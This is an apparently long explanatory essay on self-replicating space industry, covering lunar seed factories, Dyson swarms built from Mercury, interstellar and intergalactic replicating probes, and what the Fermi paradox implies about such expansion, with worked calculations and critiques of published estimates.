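Later proposals try to reduce the mass launched from Earth. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) begins with machines that can't copy themselves. The first set has a mass of 7.7 tonnes and includes diggers, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people would operate from Earth. It builds a second generation from poor alloys, which makes the machines 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Each later generation improves on the one before, and the sixth makes everything it needs.

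In one model, building an industry in space takes about 20 years. Landing 12 tonnes in total produces an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 robots. Landing 41 tonnes allows faster growth, to as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

These results depend heavily on how fast the machines work. The faster case assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms when the team wrote. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which should be much quicker. Sunlight also matters, because the industry ends up less than a tenth as large if the factory has power 40 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

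Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is more optimistic about speed. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, he expects one self-replicating machine on the Moon to multiply into about a million in six years if each generation takes six months. His formula gives that result only if every machine makes two copies per generation, tripling the population. If each made one copy, there would be 4,096 machines after six years.

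Ellery also argues that growth like this would outpace the rate at which investors discount future income. That is true only if customers keep buying, because if the price collapses, income won't rise a millionfold along with output.

*Lunar Based Self Replicating Solar Factory* (Lewis-Weber, 2016) describes a factory on the Moon that would build parts for solar power satellites, along with an electromagnetic launcher, or mass driver, to send them into space. According to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), the satellites would orbit the Earth and supply it with cheap energy.

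Forecasts in this field have a poor record. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes an earlier plan which projected that by 2000 there would be pilot plants that could partly copy themselves, with doubling times as short as two months.

### Parts that would still come from Earth

A factory's "closure" is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. *Are self-replicating machines feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) calls the need for almost complete closure the most critical issue. Earlier studies had settled for 90 to 96 per cent, while the NASA team aimed for 100 per cent and included a seven-tonne plant for making chips.

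Even a small share of imported parts matters, because imports have to grow along with the factory. Electronics make up about 5 per cent of the mass of Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines. If Earth still supplied that share when the industry reached 40,000 tonnes, rockets would have to land about 2,000 tonnes of electronics on the Moon, compared with 41 tonnes of equipment in the original plan. Metzger and colleagues therefore expect the fifth generation of machines to make its own chips, using equipment that the fourth generation built with chips from Earth.

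Ellery would replace modern chips with vacuum tubes, which need only metals and glass, and copper wiring with an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. By 2017 his group had 3D-printed the magnetic cores of electric motors but had not printed any electronics. A simple circuit modelled on two nerve cells had steered a small rover around obstacles.

Vacuum tubes would be a serious handicap for a factory run by AI, because a single advanced AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and a machine with that many tubes would be enormous. The factory would have to import its chips or take its instructions from Earth. Remote control is possible on the Moon, where a signal's round trip takes about 2.5 seconds, but in the main asteroid belt it takes at least 20 minutes. Tolley (2017) concludes in *Robotic Asteroid Mining* that machines working on distant asteroids would have to make most decisions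 themselves.

Materials can be as hard to replace as chips. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* points out that a lunar factory also needs pure chemicals, electrodes and reference samples for its measuring instruments. The Moon's surface may not supply everything, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that adding material from asteroids would make complete closure possible. The paper also proposes nuclear power, because most of the Moon has two weeks of darkness at a time.

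### What exists in 2026

Most of this remains on paper. The table separates what people have done from what they have announced or proposed.

| Activity | Done | Announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Using local material | An instrument on a NASA rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023 | Plants that make oxygen, metal and solar cells from lunar soil |
| Mining asteroids | A NASA probe brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023 | Commercial mines |
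| Assembly in orbit | Astronauts and robot arms put together the International Space Station from modules built on Earth | Robots that build large structures from raw material |
| Computing in orbit | The company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025 | Google plans two test satellites by early 2027; SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites |
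| Lunar factories | None | Elon Musk said in February 2026 that his AI company would need one to build satellites |

Announced plans are weak evidence of what will happen. Ellery expected NASA's Resource Prospector mission to test how to extract lunar resources, but NASA cancelled it in 2018. Tolley described a start-up, SpaceFab, that hoped to bring back an asteroid sample within ten years and have a mining craft five years later. He also mentioned two better-funded companies, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, but new owners had bought both by early 2019, before either had mined anything.

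Getting to orbit has become cheaper. Metzger and colleagues used a typical launch price of $10,000 a kilogram and assumed that landing one kilogram on the Moon means launching about four, so launching their 12-tonne seed would cost about $480 million. In 2024 SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million, or roughly $4,000 a kilogram with a full load, which would reduce the total to about $190 million. Neither total includes the landers, the remote operators or the development of the machines. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a lunar outpost and the hardware for a starter industry would together take less than 30 per cent of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station.

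Cheap launch helps space industry, but Tolley notes that it could also make material from Earth cheaper than material mined in space, at least for use near the Earth. If AI improved rockets faster than mining robots, the case for a lunar factory could weaken for some years.

Orbital data centres show how industry in space might develop. Their product is information, which costs almost nothing to send to Earth, so they don't need to find buyers for metal in orbit. They could also create demand for large numbers of solar panels. But sunlight is the only space resource that a data centre launched from Earth uses. Building one from lunar silicon and metal would require nearly all the technology needed for a self-copying factory.

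### Forty-four doublings

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 21 trillion times the world's present energy use. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level. The table shows some of the steps on the way.

| Energy use | Doublings from today | Time at 3 per cent a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 315 years | 13 years |
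| One millionth of the Sun's output | 24 | 570 years | 24 years |
| One thousandth of the Sun's output | 34 | 810 years | 34 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,040 years | 44 years |

At least 31 of these doublings have to happen in space, and probably a few more, because waste heat and land shortages would limit industry on Earth before it used all the planet's sunlight. The last doubling captures half of the Sun's output, so a swarm of collectors could still let half of the light through a year before it was complete.

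The 44-year figure also assumes that growth in space continues from the present size of industry on Earth. A lunar factory that started with 1.7 megawatts and received no further help would need about 68 doublings. At one doubling a year, it would take the first 23 years to reach today's energy use.

### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm needs a great deal of material as well as time. In the best-known plan for building one, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take it from Mercury, which is rich in iron and close to the Sun. Collectors in orbit would send energy to the planet, where machines would use it to launch more material for more collectors. The calculation makes five assumptions:

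1. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful energy at Mercury.
2. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
3. A tenth of the available energy lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
4. Turning the material into collectors and moving them into position takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

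Spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere the size of its orbit gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, of which 300 go into lifting material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, and each square metre of collector requires lifting nearly eight kilograms. A collector can therefore supply the energy to launch the material for another one in less than three days.

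The five-year wait is the main limit on growth. In Binder's formula from the previous section, g = be^(−gL), L is five years and b is about 135, because one collector can launch the material for that many more in a year. Growth settles at about 98 per cent a year, so the swarm doubles every eight and a half months.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. They say the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works, and the formula largely supports this. The doubling time would rise to just over 13 months if only a hundredth of the energy went into lifting instead of a tenth, or to about 15 months if processing took ten years instead of five.

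However, the calculation treats energy as the only limit. The first square kilometre of panels would supply enough energy to lift about a million tonnes of material a year, but machines would have to mine all of it. NASA's lunar factory would make only 100 tonnes of machinery a year, so the plan begins with far larger industry. The miners, refineries and launchers would also have to double every eight and a half months. If the project began with one 100-tonne factory that doubled every year, its total output would match Mercury's mass after about 62 years. That is still very fast, but it is twice as long as in the original calculation. The estimate also assumes that the factories work as well near the Sun as they would on the Moon.

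### The heat problem

The plan also requires removing a huge amount of heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that a planet that received the Sun's whole output and turned it all into heat would reach about 97,000 kelvin. Any machine on the surface would vaporize well below that temperature.

The time the project would need at a bearable temperature follows from two quantities. Pulling all of Mercury's material apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. A surface of area A at temperature T can radiate heat at a rate of

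$$P = \sigma A T^4$$

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^−8 in standard units, and Mercury's area is 7.4 × 10^13 square metres. The essay assumes that every joule of useful work produces a joule of waste heat. The minimum time is then 1.8 × 10^30 divided by P.

| Surface temperature | Heat the surface can radiate | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 watts | 13,600 years |
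| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10^19 watts | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 watts | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 watts | 53 years |

Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000. The most heat-resistant solids melt at about 4,000. Even the case in the last row, in which nearly everything else on the planet has boiled, takes longer than the original plan.

The times in the table are optimistic in two ways. Mercury's surface shrinks as material leaves, which makes each time about two thirds longer if the temperature stays the same. Armstrong and Sandberg also allocate only a tenth of the energy to lifting material. If all the rest became heat on the planet, there would be nine joules of waste heat for each useful joule, and the work would take nine times as long.

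Better engineering could shorten the time needed to take the planet apart. A very efficient mass driver would waste little energy, and factories in orbit could do most of the refining. If the surface received only a tenth of a joule of heat for each joule of lifting, the time would fall from 850 years to 85. The original schedule, in which most of the planet is removed within four years, would require waste heat well under 1 per cent of the lifting energy.

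The heat limit would take effect early. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury could take in about 1.3 × 10^20 watts if half the energy did work and half became waste heat. Collectors that were one-third efficient could supply that by catching about a millionth of the Sun's light, a level they would reach after only 24 of the 44 doublings. After that, sending more energy to Mercury wouldn't speed up the work.

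### Thinner collectors and smaller bodies

Cooling the machines doesn't solve the problem, because a refrigerator also has a hot side that can melt. One option is to store the heat in Mercury's interior, but heat travels through rock far too slowly. Another is to throw material a few hundred metres up and catch it in large metal scoops on passing spacecraft. Much of the heat would then end up in the scoops, which could radiate it away from the planet, though nobody has worked out whether they would survive.

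A better reply is that the swarm may not need so much material. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely collector is a film about 0.001 millimetres thick on a frame of stiffer struts. Enough iron film for a complete swarm would have a mass of about 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's. The struts and generators would add mass, and the essay questions whether such a thin sheet could keep its shape.

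Using less of the planet also saves energy. Removing a fraction α of a planet of even density takes a share of the total energy equal to

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{5/3}$$

which is about five thirds of α when α is small. If 1 per cent of Mercury were enough, the project would need about 1.7 per cent of the energy, and the 850 years at 2,000 kelvin would become 14. One per cent would be enough for collectors averaging 0.04 kilograms per square metre, a hundredth of the original figure.

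Asteroids have weak gravity and, because they are spread out, can lose heat more easily than a single planet. Sunlight in the main belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, but builders could move finished collectors towards the Sun. The belt's total mass is only about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms. If half of that were suitable, the belt could supply less than 1 per cent of a swarm made of the original half-millimetre sheets. On the same assumption, a complete swarm of thin film would take a little over a quarter of the belt, not counting the frames.

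A partial swarm would be much easier to build. With the original heavy collectors, about a seventh of the asteroid belt could provide enough material for a swarm that captures a thousandth of the Sun's output, some 20 billion times as much energy as people use today. That swarm would need to double only ten times to be complete.

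## Crossing to other stars and galaxies

An industry that collected even a small part of the Sun's light would have energy to spare for launching spacecraft to other stars. After launch, a replicating probe has to survive the trip, slow down, find material and build a copy of itself. A heavier probe takes more energy to launch and more fuel to stop. The two best-known designs differ in mass by a factor of nearly 17 million.

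### From 500 tonnes to 30 grams

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) builds on Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. Freitas's version would stop there and carry a seed factory of 443 tonnes, which later writers round up to 500.

The trip would take about 51 years at up to 12 per cent of the speed of light. The seed would then land on a small moon of a giant planet, where its robots would spend 500 years building a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory would need another 500 years to make one new probe, so the first copy would be ready a thousand years after landing. Each probe burns 10 million tonnes of deuterium and helium-3. Floating factories would have to extract this fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere, where helium-3 makes up less than 30 parts in a million.

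Freitas chose the first 500 years as a design target. This target implies that the seed doubles in size about every 52 years, whereas NASA's lunar factory was supposed to copy itself in one year. If the seed doubled every year, it would reach full size in about ten years.

Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit on the replicator's mass and assume 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base their argument on nature, where the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and use sunlight to build a large structure that makes more acorns. Data would add little mass, since DNA can store nearly 10^21 bits per gram. Freitas and Merkle point out that the 1980 design ignored nanotechnology, which helps explain the gap between the two masses.

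The acorn shows that a tiny object can direct the building of a large one. But an acorn grows in soil, with air and liquid water, and it produces a tree rather than a rocket. Nobody has designed a 30-gram machine that could start work on a bare asteroid.

Its AI is a problem too, because running an AI takes far more mass than storing one. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimates that a probe built around 2050 with the computing power of a human brain would have a mass of about 260 tonnes. The computers account for only 40 tonnes, and the solar cells and radiators for 100 tonnes each. Hein assumes a brain performs 10^20 calculations a second. With Binder's figure of 10^15, the same design would shrink to 2.6 kilograms, still nearly 90 times Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance. A very small probe would probably have to start with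 a simple program and build a bigger computer before it could run an advanced AI.

### Slowing down

A rocket brakes by throwing exhaust forwards. It has to carry all the fuel for this from the start, and the fuel it burns first must slow down the fuel it will burn later. Armstrong and Sandberg use the relativistic rocket equation, which can be rearranged as

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{w}\right)$$

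Here m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed the rocket has to lose, c is the speed of light and w is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c. The function artanh is close to v/c at low speeds but grows without limit as v approaches c. The exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that turns into energy:

$$w = \sqrt{2\eta - \eta^2}$$

Fission converts less than a thousandth of the fuel's mass into energy, and fusion converts a little under four thousandths. The table lists the mass a probe would need when it starts braking in order to deliver a 30-gram replicator.

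| Speed before braking | Fission (w = 0.040) | Fusion (w = 0.084) | Antimatter (w = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent of light speed | 31 tonnes | 20 kg | 0.08 kg |
| 80 per cent | 32 million tonnes | 13.6 tonnes | 0.2 kg |
| 99 per cent | more than the mass of Jupiter | 1.3 billion tonnes | 3.2 kg |

Armstrong and Sandberg choose speeds of 50 per cent of the speed of light for fission, 80 per cent for fusion and 99 per cent for antimatter. They round the corresponding probe masses up to 35 tonnes, 15 tonnes and 5 kilograms.

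These masses are extremely sensitive to the engine's performance. For a fission-powered probe travelling at half the speed of light, the exponent is about 13.8. If the exhaust is a fifth slower, the exponent rises to 17.3 and the mass increases about thirtyfold, to roughly 1,000 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engine gets 90 per cent of the energy that fission could in theory provide, but they say current reactor designs could reach over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the mass would be about 3,500 tonnes.

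Freitas's more detailed fusion design is less encouraging. His probe needs about 107 tonnes of vehicle for each tonne of payload to stop from 12 per cent of light speed, which implies an effective exhaust speed of only 2.6 per cent of light speed. At that exhaust speed, stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80 per cent of light speed would take a vehicle of over 90 trillion tonnes. But *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses an exhaust speed of 11.9 per cent for fusion, which would reduce the 13.6 tonnes to about 300 kilograms. Nobody can say what a fusion probe would weigh without knowing much more about how its engine would work.

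A probe might avoid carrying most of this fuel by slowing down with, for example, a magnetic sail, which pushes against charged particles at the destination. Hein suggests combining one with an electric sail. Armstrong and Sandberg leave such methods out to be conservative. If sails worked at these speeds, the figures in the table would matter much less.

### Launching from a fixed installation

Using a rocket to accelerate as well as to stop would multiply the mass a second time. Freitas's probe needs 107,000 tonnes to stop its 1,000-tonne payload and 10.7 million tonnes to accelerate. A fission probe that used its own engine to reach half the speed of light and then stop would need 32 million tonnes for a 30-gram payload.

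Armstrong and Sandberg therefore leave the launcher behind. It could be a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pull the probe forwards, or a laser or particle beam that pushes it. They assume that at least half of the launcher's energy goes into the probe.

The distance needed to accelerate a probe may be a bigger problem than efficiency. Even at 10,000 times the acceleration of gravity on Earth, a coilgun would have to be about 600 million kilometres long to reach 80 per cent of light speed, or four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A beam needs no barrel, but it would have to stay focused on the probe over a similar distance.

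### Dust and decay

At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive and repair anything up to that. If a probe has cross-section A and travels a distance d through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, the number of probes needed for an average of one to arrive is

$$R = e^{A\rho d}$$

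On the way to the farthest galaxies, a probe at 99 per cent of light speed would meet about 3.4 dangerous grains on average, so R, the average number of probes needed for one to arrive, is about 31. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending 40 to each galaxy to "guarantee" an arrival, but 40 probes give only about a 73 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A 95 per cent chance would take about 90. For the slower probes R is below 2, so they propose sending two.

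Doubling the number of spare probes would be feasible, but more dust might make the plan impractical. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, it would take about 700 trillion probes to reach each of the farthest galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg say dust and engine efficiency are the most vulnerable parts of their plan.

The calculation also assumes that the probe has a cross-section of only one square centimetre. A 35-tonne fission probe made entirely of uranium would be a rod about 18 kilometres long. A rod ten centimetres square would be a manageable 180 metres long, but under the same dust model it would hit about five dangerous grains, and reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take roughly 130 probes. A thicker probe could carry a shield, which might considerably reduce the number of probes needed.

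Conditions are worse inside a galaxy, where dust is much denser and gas is also a hazard. Sandberg calculates that at 87 per cent of light speed, thin interstellar gas would deliver about 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that probes might have to set out for other galaxies from staging points outside the Milky Way.

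Armstrong and Sandberg say intergalactic travel differs from interstellar travel mainly in taking longer, provided the probe's contents stay inert. However, some of the fuel would decay on the way. Their fusion figure comes from a reaction between deuterium and tritium, and half of the tritium would decay in about 12 years. Freitas's mixture of deuterium and helium-3 would avoid this problem, because it is stable and gives about as much energy. Uranium-235, the fission fuel, has a half-life of about 700 million years. That is ample for a trip to Andromeda, but over 98 per cent of the fission probe's targets are more than a billion light-years away. On a trip that long, less than a seventh of the uranium would be left for braking. The probe would need to carry a longer-lived material, such as thorium, and turn it into fuel on arrival.

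### Six hours of sunlight

The energy needed to launch a probe of mass m is

$$E = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}} - 1\right)mc^2$$

A 15-tonne fusion probe travelling at 80 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10^20 joules, about a year and a half of the world's present energy use. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies need about 1.4 × 10^30 joules. If collectors around the Sun turn a third of its light into useful energy and the launcher loses half of that, launching all the probes takes six hours of the Sun's output. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, takes its title from this estimate.

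The table compares their three cases, with distances as they are today. The last column assumes that launch energy rises in proportion to the replicator's mass.

| Rocket and launch speed | Farthest reach, in light-years | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed, 30-gram replicator | Sun's output needed, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 50 per cent of light speed | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 940 years |
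| Fusion, 80 per cent | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter, 99 per cent | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,400 years |

Six hours is how long the Sun takes to emit the energy needed for the launches, not a launch schedule. Launching 1.5 billion probes in that time would mean sending off about 70,000 every second. Armstrong and Sandberg also don't expect anyone to devote the Sun's entire output to the project. With a thousandth of that output, collecting the energy would take 250 days.

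The project would also be only the start of the settlement. Each arriving replicator would have to build its own solar collectors and send probes to the surrounding stars. Because every launch site aims at a very large number of targets at once, two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star.

With the 500-tonne replicator, launching the probes by fusion rocket would take the Sun's entire output for 11,400 years, or a thousandth of it for 11 million years. Both periods are short compared with journeys that last billions of years, so the heavier machine doesn't rule out intergalactic settlement, but the launch would take substantial resources. Each probe would have a mass of 250 million tonnes, most of it fuel. If the fuel were deuterium and helium-3, and Freitas's figure for helium-3 is right, builders would have to process more than an Earth's mass of gas from a planet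 like Jupiter.

### The edge of the reachable universe

Most of the visible universe is out of reach of any probe, however good, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now, and therefore anything else leaving now, can only reach places within 16.5 billion light-years, measured at today's distances. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that are observable in principle.

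A probe that maintains a constant fraction f of the speed of light gets f times as far as light does, so the volume of space and the number of galaxies it can reach are proportional to f³. On Ord's figures, it could reach about 2.5 billion galaxies at 50 per cent of light speed but only 20 million at 10 per cent.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 50 per cent of the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies. This is much lower than Ord's estimate, partly because their probes coast. The expansion of space reduces a coasting probe's momentum, so a probe launched at half the speed of light would slow to about 28 per cent by the time distances between galaxies had doubled. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, which gives them about a third as many galaxies in a given volume as Ord.

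Sandberg reports that a probe could travel 7.5 billion light-years instead of 4.0 billion if it stopped every billion years and then accelerated back to 50 per cent of light speed. That would bring more than six times as many galaxies within reach. The probe would need another launch installation at every stop.

Even at the speed of light, probes would take about 30 billion years to reach half of the accessible galaxies and about 100 billion years to reach 99 per cent of them. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old. Many stars would still be burning when the probes arrived. But the expansion of the universe would prevent signals from any probe that went more than about 8 billion light-years from ever reaching Earth, so whoever paid for such a probe would have to want the settlement for its own sake.

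The expansion of the universe will not carry the nearest galaxies out of reach, because gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and some 50 smaller galaxies together as the Local Group. A trip to Andromeda at half the speed of light would take five million years.

All these limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model. If the acceleration stopped, the limits might not apply.

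### The nearest stars

Travel between stars demands far less of an engine than travel between galaxies, because a probe can go more slowly. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fission engine, a 500-tonne replicator moving at 12 per cent of light speed would need a mass of about 10,000 tonnes, including fuel, before braking. If the exhaust were a fifth slower, that mass would roughly double, compared with the thirtyfold increase at 50 per cent of light speed. At the lower speed, the trip to Proxima Centauri would take 35 years.

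At these speeds, a probe can take longer to copy itself than to travel between stars. If every probe crossed six light-years in 51 years and then spent a thousand years making its first copy, as in Freitas's design, settlement would spread at 0.6 per cent of light speed and take about 13 million years to reach the far side of the Milky Way. If faster industry cut the copying time to ten years, settlement would spread about 17 times as fast with the same spacecraft and reach the far side in under 800,000 years.

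Present spacecraft are far slower than 12 per cent of light speed. Voyager 1 moves at less than 0.006 per cent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached about 0.06 per cent, or 190 kilometres a second, but only by falling towards the Sun. A kilogram moving at 12 per cent of light speed would have about 4.5 million times the kinetic energy of a kilogram of Voyager 1 at its current speed.

Light sails are the most developed proposal for closing this gap. Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded project announced in 2016, proposed using a 100-gigawatt laser to push sails carrying gram-sized instruments to 20 per cent of light speed. The sails would fly past their target without stopping. Hein also proposes a laser sail, but for a probe of hundreds of tonnes. Starshot's laser would push a 260-tonne probe with a force of about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult, and would take about 370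 years to accelerate it to 10 per cent of light speed. Launching a working replicator by sail would require a far more powerful laser or a far smaller replicator.

*Self replicating probes in SETI* describes how a replicating spacecraft could be built from asteroid material and calls the technology "under development and imminent". "Under development" is fair, but "imminent" is hard to accept when nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock even on Earth, where engineers could fix it.

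### What faster research could change

A large increase in research could help with most of the engineering. AI systems could look for better shields, braking sails and ways to refine asteroid rock, and could shrink the computers a probe has to carry. Making the replicator lighter would probably help most, since launch energy and braking fuel both fall in proportion to its mass.

Physics limits how much research can improve rocket engines. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 per cent of the fuel's mass as energy, so research can't raise a fusion rocket's exhaust speed much above Sandberg's figure of 11.9 per cent of the speed of light. Antimatter would allow a much higher exhaust speed, but builders would have to manufacture it, and laboratories have so far made only billionths of a gram. The dust between galaxies would also remain, though research could reveal how much there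 is.

Rapid progress can also be a reason to wait. Sandberg points out that a later, faster probe arrives first if the time it saves on the journey is longer than the delay. For example, a probe flying to Proxima Centauri at 10 per cent of light speed would take 42 years. One that left 20 years later at 20 per cent of light speed would arrive a year before it. For a destination a billion light-years away, a speed gain of one part in a billion would justify waiting a year.

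Waiting for faster probes stops being worthwhile once speeds approach that of light. Going from 80 to 99 per cent of light speed shortens a journey by less than a fifth but raises the fusion probe's mass from 13.6 tonnes to 1.3 billion tonnes.

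## What the empty sky says about expansion

If people can build replicating probes, another civilization may have built them already. The Milky Way is about 10 billion years old. Even probes that took a thousand years to copy themselves at every stop could reach its far side in about 13 million years, just over a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody has found a probe, an alien settlement or a Dyson swarm. Universe Today retells a story in which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950, "Where is everybody?" Astronomers call this puzzle the Fermi paradox.

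The puzzle comes from five premises that can't all be true:

1. Many civilisations have arisen near enough to reach us, most of them long before ours.
2. Some of them developed the technology to expand between the stars.
3. Expansion is fast compared with the age of the galaxy.
4. At least one civilisation that could expand chose to.
5. We would notice the results.

The second and third premises are close to the claim that expansion is easy for an advanced civilisation. How much the silence counts against that claim depends on how sure one was of the other premises. Suppose someone initially gives a 50 per cent probability to expansion being easy, and accepts that if it were easy and civilisations were common, they would have produced something we could see. The silence then rules out only the combination of easy expansion and common civilisations.

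| Initial probability that civilisations are common | Probability that expansion is easy, after the silence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 per cent |

(The table assumes that the two questions are independent at the start.) To someone who thinks civilisations are rare, the empty sky is therefore almost no evidence against expansion, but to someone who thinks they are everywhere, it is strong evidence against it.

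### Hart, Tipler and Sagan's reply

*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, by the astronomer Michael Hart (1975), starts from what he called "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. Hart imagined ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light to colonise the 100 nearest stars, and those colonies then sending out ships of their own. With no pauses between voyages, they would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time.

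Other civilisations would therefore have had time to get here unless they set out less than about two million years ago. That is about one 5,000th of the galaxy's age, so Hart thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first two spacefaring species had appeared so close together. He concluded that we are probably the first. The coincidence would be smaller if civilisations could only have arisen in the last billion years, but two million years is still only one five-hundredth of that period.

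Hart mostly had crewed ships in mind. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler based the argument on machines instead. He estimated that a self-copying probe with human-level intelligence could explore or settle the galaxy in less than 300 million years, using rockets no better than those of the time. That is only 3 per cent of the galaxy's age, so his version needs no breakthrough in engines. Tipler extended the conclusion to the Local Group of galaxies in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007).

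A conference paper, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, defends Tipler by arguing that any technologically capable species will develop such probes and that there is no sign of them in the solar system, including the asteroid belt. The second point is weak because spacecraft have looked closely at only about twenty of more than a million known asteroids, so a dormant probe could easily have escaped notice. Hart's Fact A is much better established, but it concerns only beings who came here and stayed.

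Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Hart and Tipler had overestimated how fast settlement would spread. They also questioned whether civilisations would want unlimited expansion and whether colonies would last for millions of years. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev (2026), they also argued that probes that copied themselves without restraint could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, so advanced civilisations might refuse to build them.

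Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, answers that this objection applies only to probes with very primitive instructions. A probe's instructions could limit copying to 40 doublings, which would produce about a trillion probes, enough for several at every star in the galaxy. Random copying errors could corrupt that limit, but Olson sees no fundamental barrier to protecting the instructions from them.

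### From one galaxy to millions

Armstrong and Sandberg's work on intergalactic probes makes the silence harder to explain, because visitors could have come from other galaxies. A probe that left two billion years ago at 80 per cent of the speed of light and kept that speed would have travelled 1.6 billion light-years. About seven million bright galaxies lie within that distance, according to the galaxy counts used in their estimates. An explanation that covers only the Milky Way would not explain why we see no visitors from the millions of others.

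Olson models expansion on this scale like bubbles forming in a liquid. Expanding civilisations appear at random places and times, and each fills a growing sphere. The share of the universe that none of them has reached by time t is

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right)$$

Here f is the number of new expanders per unit of volume and time, and V is the volume that an expander starting at time t′ has reached by time t. The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a given place if they could overlap.

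The astronomer David Kipping has used a similar model to estimate how rare expansion must be. He calls any expanding wave, of machines, settlers or anything else, an "infection". According to Universe Today, he found that if infections start in more than one in 100,000 galaxies and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, they would by now have reached 99.9 per cent of the universe. He concludes that fewer than one in 10 quadrillion star systems has ever started one.

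By Olson's formula, 99.9 per cent coverage means that about seven waves would have reached the average place. If waves were a tenth as common, the average would fall to 0.7, and half of the universe would still be untouched.

Kipping's limit also relies on our existence, which is weaker evidence than it looks because we could hardly have evolved in a galaxy that an infection had already made uninhabitable. Even if infections had spread through 99.9 per cent of galaxies, any remaining observers would be living in the other 0.1 per cent.

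### If civilisations are rare

The simplest answer is that the first premise is false. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by the fractions of stars with suitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by how long a civilisation remains detectable. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that some of these factors are so uncertain that multiplying best guesses is misleading.

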